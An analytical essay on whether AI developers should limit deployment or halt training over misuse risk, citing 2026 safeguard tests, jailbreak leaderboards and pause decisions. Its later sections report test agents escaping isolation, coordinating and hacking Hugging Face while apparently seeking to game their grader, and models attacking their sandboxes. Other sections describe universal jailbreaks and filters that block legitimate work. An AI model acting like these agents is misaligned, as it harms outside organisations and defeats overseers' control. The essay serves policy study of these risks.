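Vetted access does well in the example partly because the example assumes the same tiny share of malicious users in a much smaller group. But a real attacker who wants the model would apply for access. If one is approved, the expected number of attacks is 1 × 0.02 = 0.02, which is the same as with the filters and a hundred times the figure in the table. Vetting is therefore worth having only if it is good at identifying attackers.

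Anterola and colleagues allow for this in a fuller version of the calculation. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, they estimate the extra yearly cybercrime under five forms of access: about $136 billion with open weights, $68 billion with public access through the developer's servers, $39 billion with safety filters, $0.3 billion with vetted access and less than $0.01 billion if only the developer uses it. In their model, vetting removes 99.9 percent of the danger from the least skilled criminals but only 91 percent of it from state hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

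The researchers say they guessed the effects of each kind of access, and their model doesn't count the benefits of AI that helps defenders. So I would put little weight on the exact figures and more on the model's structure, in which the same ability can do very different amounts of harm depending on who has access to it.

Assuming that a fixed share of attackers gets past the safeguards is another simplification, because most safeguards can be beaten with enough time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats safeguards as a delay. It estimates risk by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the damage from a successful attempt, and the average chance of success, given how long different attackers are willing to keep trying. If an attacker needs 30 days of the model's help and getting around the safeguards takes another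 60, anyone who would give up before day 90 fails to get all the help they need.

Delay also gives the developer time to react. In one of their simulations, someone finds a method that defeats all the safeguards at once, and the risk takes three months to climb above the acceptable level. A developer that can fix its safeguards or restrict access within a month stays below that level. The inputs are examples rather than measurements, but the simulation illustrates why it helps that a developer can tighten limits after release when the model stays on its servers.

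### What each remedy gives up

Almost any measure against misuse also blocks some good uses. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

- the value ratio, which is the harm from misuse divided by the benefit from good use;
- the targetedness ratio, which compares how much a measure reduces misuse with how much it reduces good use.

If both reductions are percentages, a measure does more good than harm when the product of the two ratios is above 1. For example, if a model does $100 million of good and $10 million of harm, its value ratio is 0.1. A filter that prevents 90 percent of the harm and 3 percent of the good has a targetedness ratio of 30, so the product is 3. The filter prevents $9 million of harm and gives up $3 million of good. Withholding the model altogether prevents all of the harm and all of the good, so its targetedness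 ratio is 1 and the product is 0.1. Never training a model also has a targetedness ratio of 1, so it does more good than harm only if the model's misuse would do more harm than its good uses would do good.

A filter can be more targeted when dangerous requests look different from innocent ones. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who used a drug-discovery model to look for poisons in 2021 and got more than 40,000 candidate toxins within hours. A company offering such a model could block results above a set toxicity and let approved researchers apply for them. Fraudulent emails are much harder to filter, because a message written to trick one person can look just like marketing.

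Safeguards already block some innocent work. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) put 73 harmless science questions to four AI systems. Claude gave the sparsest answers, including some apparent refusals of legitimate questions. Gemini scored very high on the harmless questions but seemed to miss the warning signs in a second set with subtly harmful intent. If access is limited to vetted users, students and small companies may lack the credentials to qualify. Anderljung and Hazell also warn that if academics lose access to advanced models, society becomes worse at finding flaws in those models.

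A deployment limit restricts people who could use the model today, whereas a training halt doesn't affect them but delays the benefits of later models, including in medicine and in defence against cyberattacks. A halt may therefore seem less harmful than it is, because nobody can identify the patients a later model would have helped.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, weighs the deaths that the delay might fail to prevent against the risk it might reduce. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself, and he supports restraint mainly because of loss of control. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. Even if safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would prevent all those deaths, he argues, another year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI by about one percentage point.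 He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for at least a few years.

By the same test, a training halt does much less to prevent misuse of a model that people already use. A year without new training runs does not reduce that risk unless someone also limits the model or improves society's defences. Carlsmith notes that the danger of a biological catastrophe may well grow during a pause, as AI gives more people the relevant abilities.

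### When one success is too many

The attack rates in the table are a serious objection to relying on limits. After safeguards have stopped nine attackers out of ten, the remaining rate of 0.02 successful attacks a year gives about an 18 percent chance of at least one within ten years, if attacks happen independently. That risk may be tolerable for ransomware, but it is much too high for an epidemic that kills millions.

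Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause great harm. It also works badly if an attacker can finish within days, because the developer would have no time to react. They leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

The objection is right about weak limits. But halting the next run leaves the existing model just as dangerous, so the developer should still start by tightening the limits, either by allowing only vetted users or by not releasing the model at all. If theft or a malicious employee makes even a model kept inside the company too great a risk, stopping the next run is not enough either. The developer would have to delete the existing model, or to have stopped an earlier run before the ability appeared.

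In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, Anderljung and Hazell accept that it may be wise not to develop or release certain kinds of dual-use systems (those with both good and harmful uses) if the problem of emerging dangerous abilities becomes severe enough.

Nobody can yet say confidently which cases these are. Righetti estimates that, without safeguards, AI able to coach people through the laboratory work and planning would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. His 90 percent range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 percent. Ordinary filters might be enough if the risk is at the bottom of that range, but even strict vetting might not be enough if it is at the top.

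Developers would also need to decide how much risk they can accept. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI companies have mostly avoided setting such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework zero on this point because its capability thresholds come with no probabilities.

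### Stronger successors

A training halt does prevent misuse of the models that developers would otherwise have trained. This matters most if the limits on use that work now are likely to fail at the next capability level.

Suppose the next model gives each attacker an uplift of 10 percentage points instead of 2, and half of the attackers get past its safeguards instead of a tenth. With the same ten attackers, the expected number of extra attacks is 10 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.5 a year, 25 times the figure for the current model with its filters. A developer that halts training avoids this increase, as long as it keeps the current limits in place.

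A developer could also train the next model and not release it. This would prevent misuse by customers as well as a halt would, and the company could use the finished model to test better safeguards. Unlike a halt, though, it leaves the company with a model that someone may steal, that an employee may misuse, or that may cause harm itself. A company that has spent billions on a model will also find it hard not to sell it, so an outsider may reasonably trust a halt more than a promise to hold the model back.

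A halt's usefulness also depends on what happens during it. If a year's work on safeguards cut the share of attackers getting through from half to a tenth, the next model's figure would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 attacks a year. If the safeguards didn't improve, the halt would only postpone the problem. Carlsmith makes a similar point about restraint in general. Instead of a single long pause, he prefers standards that developers have to meet at each new level of ability, with a realistic way to meet them and move on.

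Under that approach, a weapons ability alone would not be enough reason to stop training. A developer would have a reason to stop over misuse only if its safeguards were likely to fail at the next capability level and it couldn't be trusted not to release the new model.

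## How well do deployment limits hold?

People have extensively tested whether safeguards are likely to fail since 2025, and the results depend on the kind of limit and on the company. The simplest limit to judge is withholding a model altogether, which Anthropic tried in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

### Withholding Mythos Preview

During Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*. The earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked it to find serious flaws overnight, and had complete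 exploits by morning. This last result may matter most for misuse, because it suggests that the model greatly helps people who could not have done the work themselves.

Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company explained that it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Some commenters suspected other motives, such as the cost of running the model. Cost may have played a part, since Anthropic charged more than twice as much for Mythos Preview as for its successor. But the danger was also real, as the research group Epoch AI concluded from about fifteen cyber benchmarks that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

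Anthropic gave the model to organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it publicly. The first recipients included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, along with roughly 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies ... access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet its security requirements before getting access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

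By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Limiting deployment therefore kept much of the model's defensive value while almost nobody could misuse it, which a training halt could not have done. However, only about 200 organisations had such tools, and Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands will probably need them.

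The withholding lasted nine weeks, until June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, a filter passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 answers many of these cybersecurity requests itself.

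Only a week before the release, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough cyber safeguards. It then declared its own ready. It may well have been right, since it had worked on them for months and brought in outside testers. But Anthropic earns money from releasing models, and it decided both when to withhold this one and when to stop withholding it. Anyone who relies on withholding instead of a training halt has to trust the company's judgment or give the decision to someone else.

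### Vetted access

The split between Fable and Mythos has lasted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version of Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, available to security teams and life scientists who pass one of two verification programmes. Anthropic can also remove the filters for one subject at a time. When it launched Mythos 5, it planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology filters off and the cyber filters still on.

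Anthropic still monitors vetted users. By default, it keeps their traffic for 30 days, which helps it spot attacks spread over many requests.

In August Anthropic added a narrower kind of access, in which customers get the model's results but can't give it instructions. For example, its Claude Security service has Mythos 5 scan a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because it lets a malicious user steer the model. A suggested repair can still help an attacker by showing where the flaw is, but the attacker would have to develop the exploit some other way.

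OpenAI has measured how much its own vetting programme opens up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares what Astra does for ordinary users with what it does under Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders:

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a trial exploit to confirm that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Mock attacks that test a system's defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

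Even vetted users get limited help. In a separate test, Astra fully completed 3.5 percent of arbitrary cyber requests with Daybreak Blue switched on.

The gap between the columns suggests that the default limits work, at least for users who don't try to get around them. It also makes an approved account very valuable to a criminal. OpenAI says the threats it plans for include stolen identities of trusted users and use beyond what it approved. Individual members must turn on stronger account security to use Daybreak Blue.

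These tests measure what an approved user can do, but not how often a company approves the wrong person. The case for vetted access depends most on that rate, and Anterola and colleagues had to guess how well vetting works.

### How refusals and filters work

Everyone else depends on refusals and filters. A developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and this behavior is stored in the model's weights. The filters are mostly classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that label text as allowed or forbidden.

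An input classifier checks the user's request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Some classifiers check the two together, because an answer that looks innocent on its own may be dangerous when combined with the question. A newer kind, often called a probe or activation classifier, checks the numbers inside the model as it runs and can detect a coming harmful answer before any of it appears.

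Astra's safeguards combine several of these. A fast classifier checks every conversation for biological, chemical or cyber content and passes anything relevant to a slower model, which reasons about whether the content breaks the rules. For riskier uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity. If the pattern looks bad, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block it or let it continue. Running the fast classifier first keeps costs down, since running a large model over every message would be very expensive.

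Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples produced from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is harmful and what is fine. Developers can change a classifier by rewriting the rules and training it again. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version in search of a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different forbidden requests. Nobody found one that got answers nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's to most of the test questions. A later version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

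The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), adds probes on the model's internal activity to the external classifiers. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real users' traffic. The low rate matters because a developer is more likely to keep a filter running if customers rarely notice it.

### How long safeguards last against experts

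The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tried. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information roughly as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

The institute compared the safeguards of two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first model's safeguards with a publicly known method. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours and a new method, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

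Seven hours is roughly a fortyfold improvement, but it is still only one working day for an expert. Someone who expects to spend months on a weapon would hardly notice the delay. The extra hours help mainly if the developer uses them to spot the attempt and close the gap, as in Clymer and colleagues' simulation.

Cyber safeguards have been broken in similar times. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

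The differences between companies are larger still. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They built attacks by combining known, widely accessible techniques, choosing 1,000 combinations at random and having an expert choose another 500. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

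| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The zeros are encouraging, but they apply only to this set of attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and those are often stronger. They also found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, although the British institute's experts had found one. The two groups may have tested different versions of the safeguards. Even so, resisting known attacks is easier than resisting a skilled person looking for a new one.

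Grok and Gemini fail the easier standard. This weakens the case for deployment limits more than any single jailbreak of a well-defended model, because someone Claude refuses can go to another company. The case depends on every developer with a dangerous model limiting its use properly, and in July 2026 two of the four tested did not.

### What a 91.5 percent refusal rate means

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak test, while GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, refused 59 percent. The test used a fixed set of prompts that OpenAI had other AI models write to get past its earlier models. The company tested the models without the filters that protect them in normal use.

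| Share of jailbreak attempts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The prompts make Sol, the older model, look worse than it would in everyday use, because they were designed to beat models like it. For the same reason, they may make Astra look better, although half came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. The 95 percent confidence interval for cyber is 88.4 to 94.4 percent for Astra and 53.9 to 64.1 percent for Sol.

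Sol's low scores also suggest that the filters block many attacks. Without them, nine out of ten of the biology attacks succeeded. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Sol with its safeguards on, though they used different prompts.

The rate is a share of prompts, and an attacker can send more than one. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past Astra, the chance of at least one success would be:

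1 − 0.915ⁿ after n attempts

That is 59 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after fifty. By this measure a persistent attacker nearly always gets something.

But an attacker rarely needs only one answer. Suppose he needs ten. If each attempt has an 8.5 percent chance of success, he would need about 118 attempts on average and would be refused about 108 times. At Sol's 41 percent, he would need only 24 attempts and be refused 14 times. Each refusal gives OpenAI another reason to review the account. OpenAI does review accounts, and it can put a suspicious user under stricter refusals, remove access to advanced abilities or ban the account. So the higher refusal rate helps more than the first calculation suggests, provided that someone monitors accounts and the attacker can't just open new ones.

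This reasoning does not hold for a universal jailbreak, because attempts are then no longer independent. Once the attacker finds the method, all ten questions go through, and he might also share it with others. The number of hours an expert needs to find such a method is therefore more informative about a determined attacker than any average refusal rate.

OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks in Astra with its filters on. One measured part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. The searches found new ways to get the model's help with developing exploits, and OpenAI put fixes in place. Four private testing companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expects to eliminate universal jailbreaks, but both aim to make them so slow and expensive to find that the company can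 react first.

### Why cyber is harder to filter than biology

A classifier reads text, and in cybersecurity the text often doesn't reveal who is dangerous. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang can both ask a model to find the flaws in the same program. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power system, which help attackers far more than defenders;
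- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other available tools would find anyway;
- benign uses, such as fixing known flaws and studying old ones.

The second group causes the most trouble. Professionals do this work every day, and its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A filter can't determine that from the request, so Fable 5 is meant to block the whole group until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users. Vetting users before granting them access is largely a way to get this missing information.

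Biology has the same problem in places. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom toxins. But most people never need a model's help with virology, so Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and still have a useful product. It could hardly have blocked programming, one of the main uses of these models.

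Biological attacks also tend to give filters more chances to catch misuse. OpenAI expects that a novice would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so it is less concerned about a single answer getting through. In a cyberattack, one answer can be enough if it reveals a serious flaw in widely used software.

### The cost in blocked work

Because filters make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Attackers who get slightly past the filter then usually reach something harmless, but legitimate users have some of their requests blocked.

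At launch, Fable 5's filters stepped in during fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Someone planning a holiday would never notice them, but a biologist could hardly use the model for work. Two months later, Anthropic retrained the biology filter and cut its interventions by about 85 percent, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most of the reduction was in health and education questions. Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their work.

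The biosecurity organisation SecureBio measured how often OpenAI's models wrongly allowed or wrongly refused requests. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless ones. Sol had refused only 66.2 percent but allowed 99 percent.

At the same rates, if ten of a million biology questions were malicious, Astra's safeguards would stop about eight of them, along with about 47,000 innocent questions. Sol's would stop between six and seven, along with about 10,000 innocent ones.

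Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio can help judge whether the stricter setting is worthwhile. The change from Sol to Astra stops another 16.7 percent of the bad requests and another 3.7 percent of the good ones, a ratio of about 4.5. If blocked requests are a fair measure of harm and benefit, the stricter setting is worthwhile when the possible harm is more than about 22 percent of the benefit. A model that could help start an epidemic might easily meet that test, but a model whose worst use is a crude computer virus might not.

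Users can still get some help when a request is blocked. Fable's users get an answer from the weaker model and a notice of the switch, and specialists can apply for vetted access. But the limits cause problems that neither arrangement solves. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out that the limits will also stop some businesses and agencies from repairing their own systems while AI-aided attacks are increasing. If the limits slow defenders more than attackers, they can add to the harm they are supposed to prevent.

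### Known failures

People have misused models despite these protections. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's tools to attack roughly 30 targets worldwide, with AI agents carrying out most of the operation. Nolan reports that Anthropic described it as the first documented cyberattack largely executed by AI. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone attackers used models to plan shootings and bombings, and terrorist groups used models in combat and daily operations. Not all of these cases involve a broken filter, and some of the help may have been available elsewhere, but they show that malicious users can get useful help from models released with safeguards.

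The best-documented failure of a newer filter happened three days after Fable 5 came out. On June 12 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

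The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, took the episode as proof that the restrictions had failed. Anthropic disagreed because, in its tests, less capable models found the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost no uplift, and only the outer part of the safety margin had failed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that US government testers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Timm and colleagues' results a month later also favour Anthropic's reading. But the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test before launch, so Schneier's scepticism about the longer run is reasonable.

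Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The fix took less than three weeks, within the month allowed in Clymer and colleagues' simulation. However, the new classifier also blocks more innocent requests during routine coding than before.

The nationality problem shows a weakness in limits that depend on identity. A company may know little about an ordinary customer beyond a payment method. Banned users can return under another name, and approved users can lend, sell or lose control of their accounts. A user can also split a harmful project across several accounts so that each part looks acceptable. OpenAI plans for this and has broadened its monitoring of high-risk users across conversations, but a company can connect accounts only when it has reason to link them.

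### Why none of this survives release of the weights

All these limits work because the model runs on computers the developer controls. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off worldwide in June because users had never received a copy. If people had already downloaded it, the order would have come too late.

Classifiers are separate programs that the developer runs alongside the model, so someone with a copy of the weights can leave them out, along with the probes that read the model's internal activity. They can also train away the refusals, so a score like Astra's 91.5 percent would be little evidence of how an attacker's copy behaves. The developer also can't repair a safeguard on that copy after someone breaks it.

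Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share one set of weights and differ only in their safeguards. Publishing the weights of the public version would therefore give everyone the version that Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

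## Can a weapons or cyber capability be dangerous before release?

A cyber capability can be dangerous before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company while OpenAI was testing them, and no malicious user was involved. The argument for deployment limits assumes that a weapons or cyber capability does little harm before release, since limits like those that separate Fable from Mythos apply to customers, and an unreleased model has none. Given the OpenAI incident, it is risky to choose between deployment limits and a training halt by the trigger's subject, such as by always treating hacking as misuse.

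### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test how well the models could turn software flaws into working attacks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

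On July 8 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents. They ran on several models and were supposed to work in isolation. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw involved could not be used to break in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, came across one another and set up a message board. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

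About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11. They were apparently trying to find out how OpenAI's scoring program worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the program would also check how they had got them, which it did not do as far as the investigators know. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

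Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20, which would be nine days after it began. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the internet. Some of these incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

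The counts may be somewhat off because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. But OpenAI itself confirms that its models got past their isolation and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

Although people started this by telling the agents to hack something, which surely made an attack more likely, the agents picked the target and knew it was out of bounds. The case therefore fits what Shah and colleagues call misalignment.

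Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, reports similar cases at Anthropic, where three Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, reached the internet from a test environment and hacked outside organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), these models did not technically escape, because Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access. This was a more ordinary mistake than OpenAI's, but that makes little difference to the organisations the models hacked.

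A deployment limit would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and a training halt, in the usual sense of "training", might not have either. The attack came out of an evaluation, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had finished training. OpenAI could have stopped every training run on July 7 and still launched the evaluation on July 8. Wijk and colleagues mention earlier incidents during training, which they did not investigate, so a halt would have removed some of the danger. But the fitting remedy for this kind of harm is to isolate running models properly and to stop running them when the isolation fails.

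Biology is different because a model that knows how to make a virus can't grow one itself. It would need a person to do the laboratory work, or control of automated equipment and a supply of materials. A developer can withhold the equipment fairly easily, and a person who knowingly helps is a malicious user. A model that can attack computers already runs on one, so it needs only a network connection to do damage. The July incident is therefore a strong objection to treating cyber triggers purely as misuse triggers, but a much weaker objection to treating biological weapons triggers that way.

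### Astra, from the first warning to release

OpenAI was testing its next model, Astra, in the same weeks as the break-in, though Astra had no part in it. This makes it possible to compare the company's response to an incident with its response to a capability trigger.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let compliant work continue. The rules required isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber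 concerns.

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Kahn dates its start to late July, before the Astra finding, so the finding can't have caused it. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until August 28, and some smaller experimental runs were still waiting after that.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, it had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and turned them into working attacks. The company released the model on September 3 but restricted its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and to vetted defenders later.

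| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which its leading models could run code or use tools that reached the internet | The break-in |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | The break-in |
| Held back the largest run until August 28 | Both, as far as OpenAI's statements separate them |
| Paused internal Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | The August 7 finding |
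| Monitored every use of Astra with tools, in addition to training and tests | The August 7 finding |
| Restricted advanced cyber functions at release | Astra's cyber capability |

Fortune (2026) divides the measures in much the same way, linking the training pause to the break-in and the extra internal security to the early evidence about Astra's abilities.

OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, and it released Astra two days after the announcement. The company clearly did not think that a Critical ability was by itself a reason to stop training. Its framework requires a halt only until it has specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI had decided that the new training environment was safe enough, so the restart was consistent with the written rule. But OpenAI judged its own readiness at every step, while a large run depended on its decision.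 John Strand, who owns a security company, told Muncaster that AI companies cannot be trusted to police themselves and that someone else needs to hold them accountable.

### Malicious users and unauthorised actions

In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI described two "pathways" by which a model like Astra could cause severe cyber harm. Malicious people could use it to attack well-protected systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI singled out the second as a danger that "applies to both internal development and external deployment".

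A model can misbehave before release, but the public cannot yet misuse it. OpenAI's November guide to managing risk is organised the same way. Its headings for research and internal deployment cover containing the model, testing its alignment and monitoring its behaviour, while misuse appears only in the heading for external deployment.

However, OpenAI introduces both pathways, including misuse by malicious users, as dangers to cover during development as well as before deployment. An employee or a thief could misuse an unreleased model.

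Amodei divides the remedies in a similar way. He thinks preventing misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them, while preventing loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back "when something looks wrong". He mentions holding a model back only for loss of control.

Safeguards against a model acting without authorisation don't necessarily work against misuse. When OpenAI's monitor flags a possible unauthorised action by Astra, it may pause the task and prompt the user to review the action. This makes sense if the user is honest and the model is misbehaving, but it would be useless against a malicious user, who would approve the action. For malicious users, OpenAI relies on filters, stricter treatment of risky accounts, and refusals, which Astra gives more reliably than Sol.

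OpenAI retested its safeguards afterward and believes the ones then in use on its released models would have prevented the break-in. The testers had turned safeguards down to measure the models' full abilities, which probably also removed a protection against the models themselves.

OpenAI also built a test based on the break-in. It gave models the hardest hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

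To see what 56 percent means, suppose a developer runs 1,000 such tests, and its isolation fails once in every 1,000 attempts. Sol would make about 560 attempts, and the chance of at least one escape would be:

1 − 0.999⁵⁶⁰ ≈ 43 percent

The failure rate is invented, and the formula assumes independent attempts. In July the attempts were not independent, because agents told each other what worked, so the real danger from a large group of agents could be higher. Isolation matters much less if a model never tries to get out, which is why OpenAI describes better alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. But Astra's zero comes from one set of staged tests, which can easily miss rare behaviour.

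### What the later pauses were for

On September 20, less than three weeks after Astra's release, another OpenAI agent gained internet access it was not supposed to have. During a test that involved searching for information, it sent questions to a public chatbot. This was trivial compared with breaking into a company, but Kahn reports that OpenAI completely stopped running its most capable models until October 1.

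OpenAI said it paused because of a gap in its network controls. It did not mention a new dangerous ability. According to Kahn, the company wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and then have testers attack the system again before it resumed. The incident was serious because it came a month after OpenAI had announced much stronger controls, which Kahn concludes were insufficient. OpenAI's account may be incomplete. Transluce, an independent research group, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

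Anthropic took longer to slow down. In August it argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of November it had changed course. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

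A model takes no actions during pretraining, so delaying pretraining over alignment makes sense only if the company is thinking ahead to the finished model. Some alignment work also has to happen early. OpenAI, for instance, credits Astra's better behaviour partly to changes it made in pretraining.

Of these pauses, only the delay to Astra's release was a response to concerns about misuse, and only in part. OpenAI says it held back parts of Astra's development and release while it tested protections against both cyber misuse and unauthorised actions. Delaying a release is a deployment limit, so this case supports the argument for such limits. The training pauses in July and September followed misbehaviour by models, as did Anthropic's earlier pause after Claude took unauthorised actions.

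Anthropic's delay to pretraining comes closest to a training halt over misuse. Better security would keep the weights from thieves, many of whom would want the model for harmful purposes. But nobody at Anthropic suggested stopping because customers might misuse the next model.

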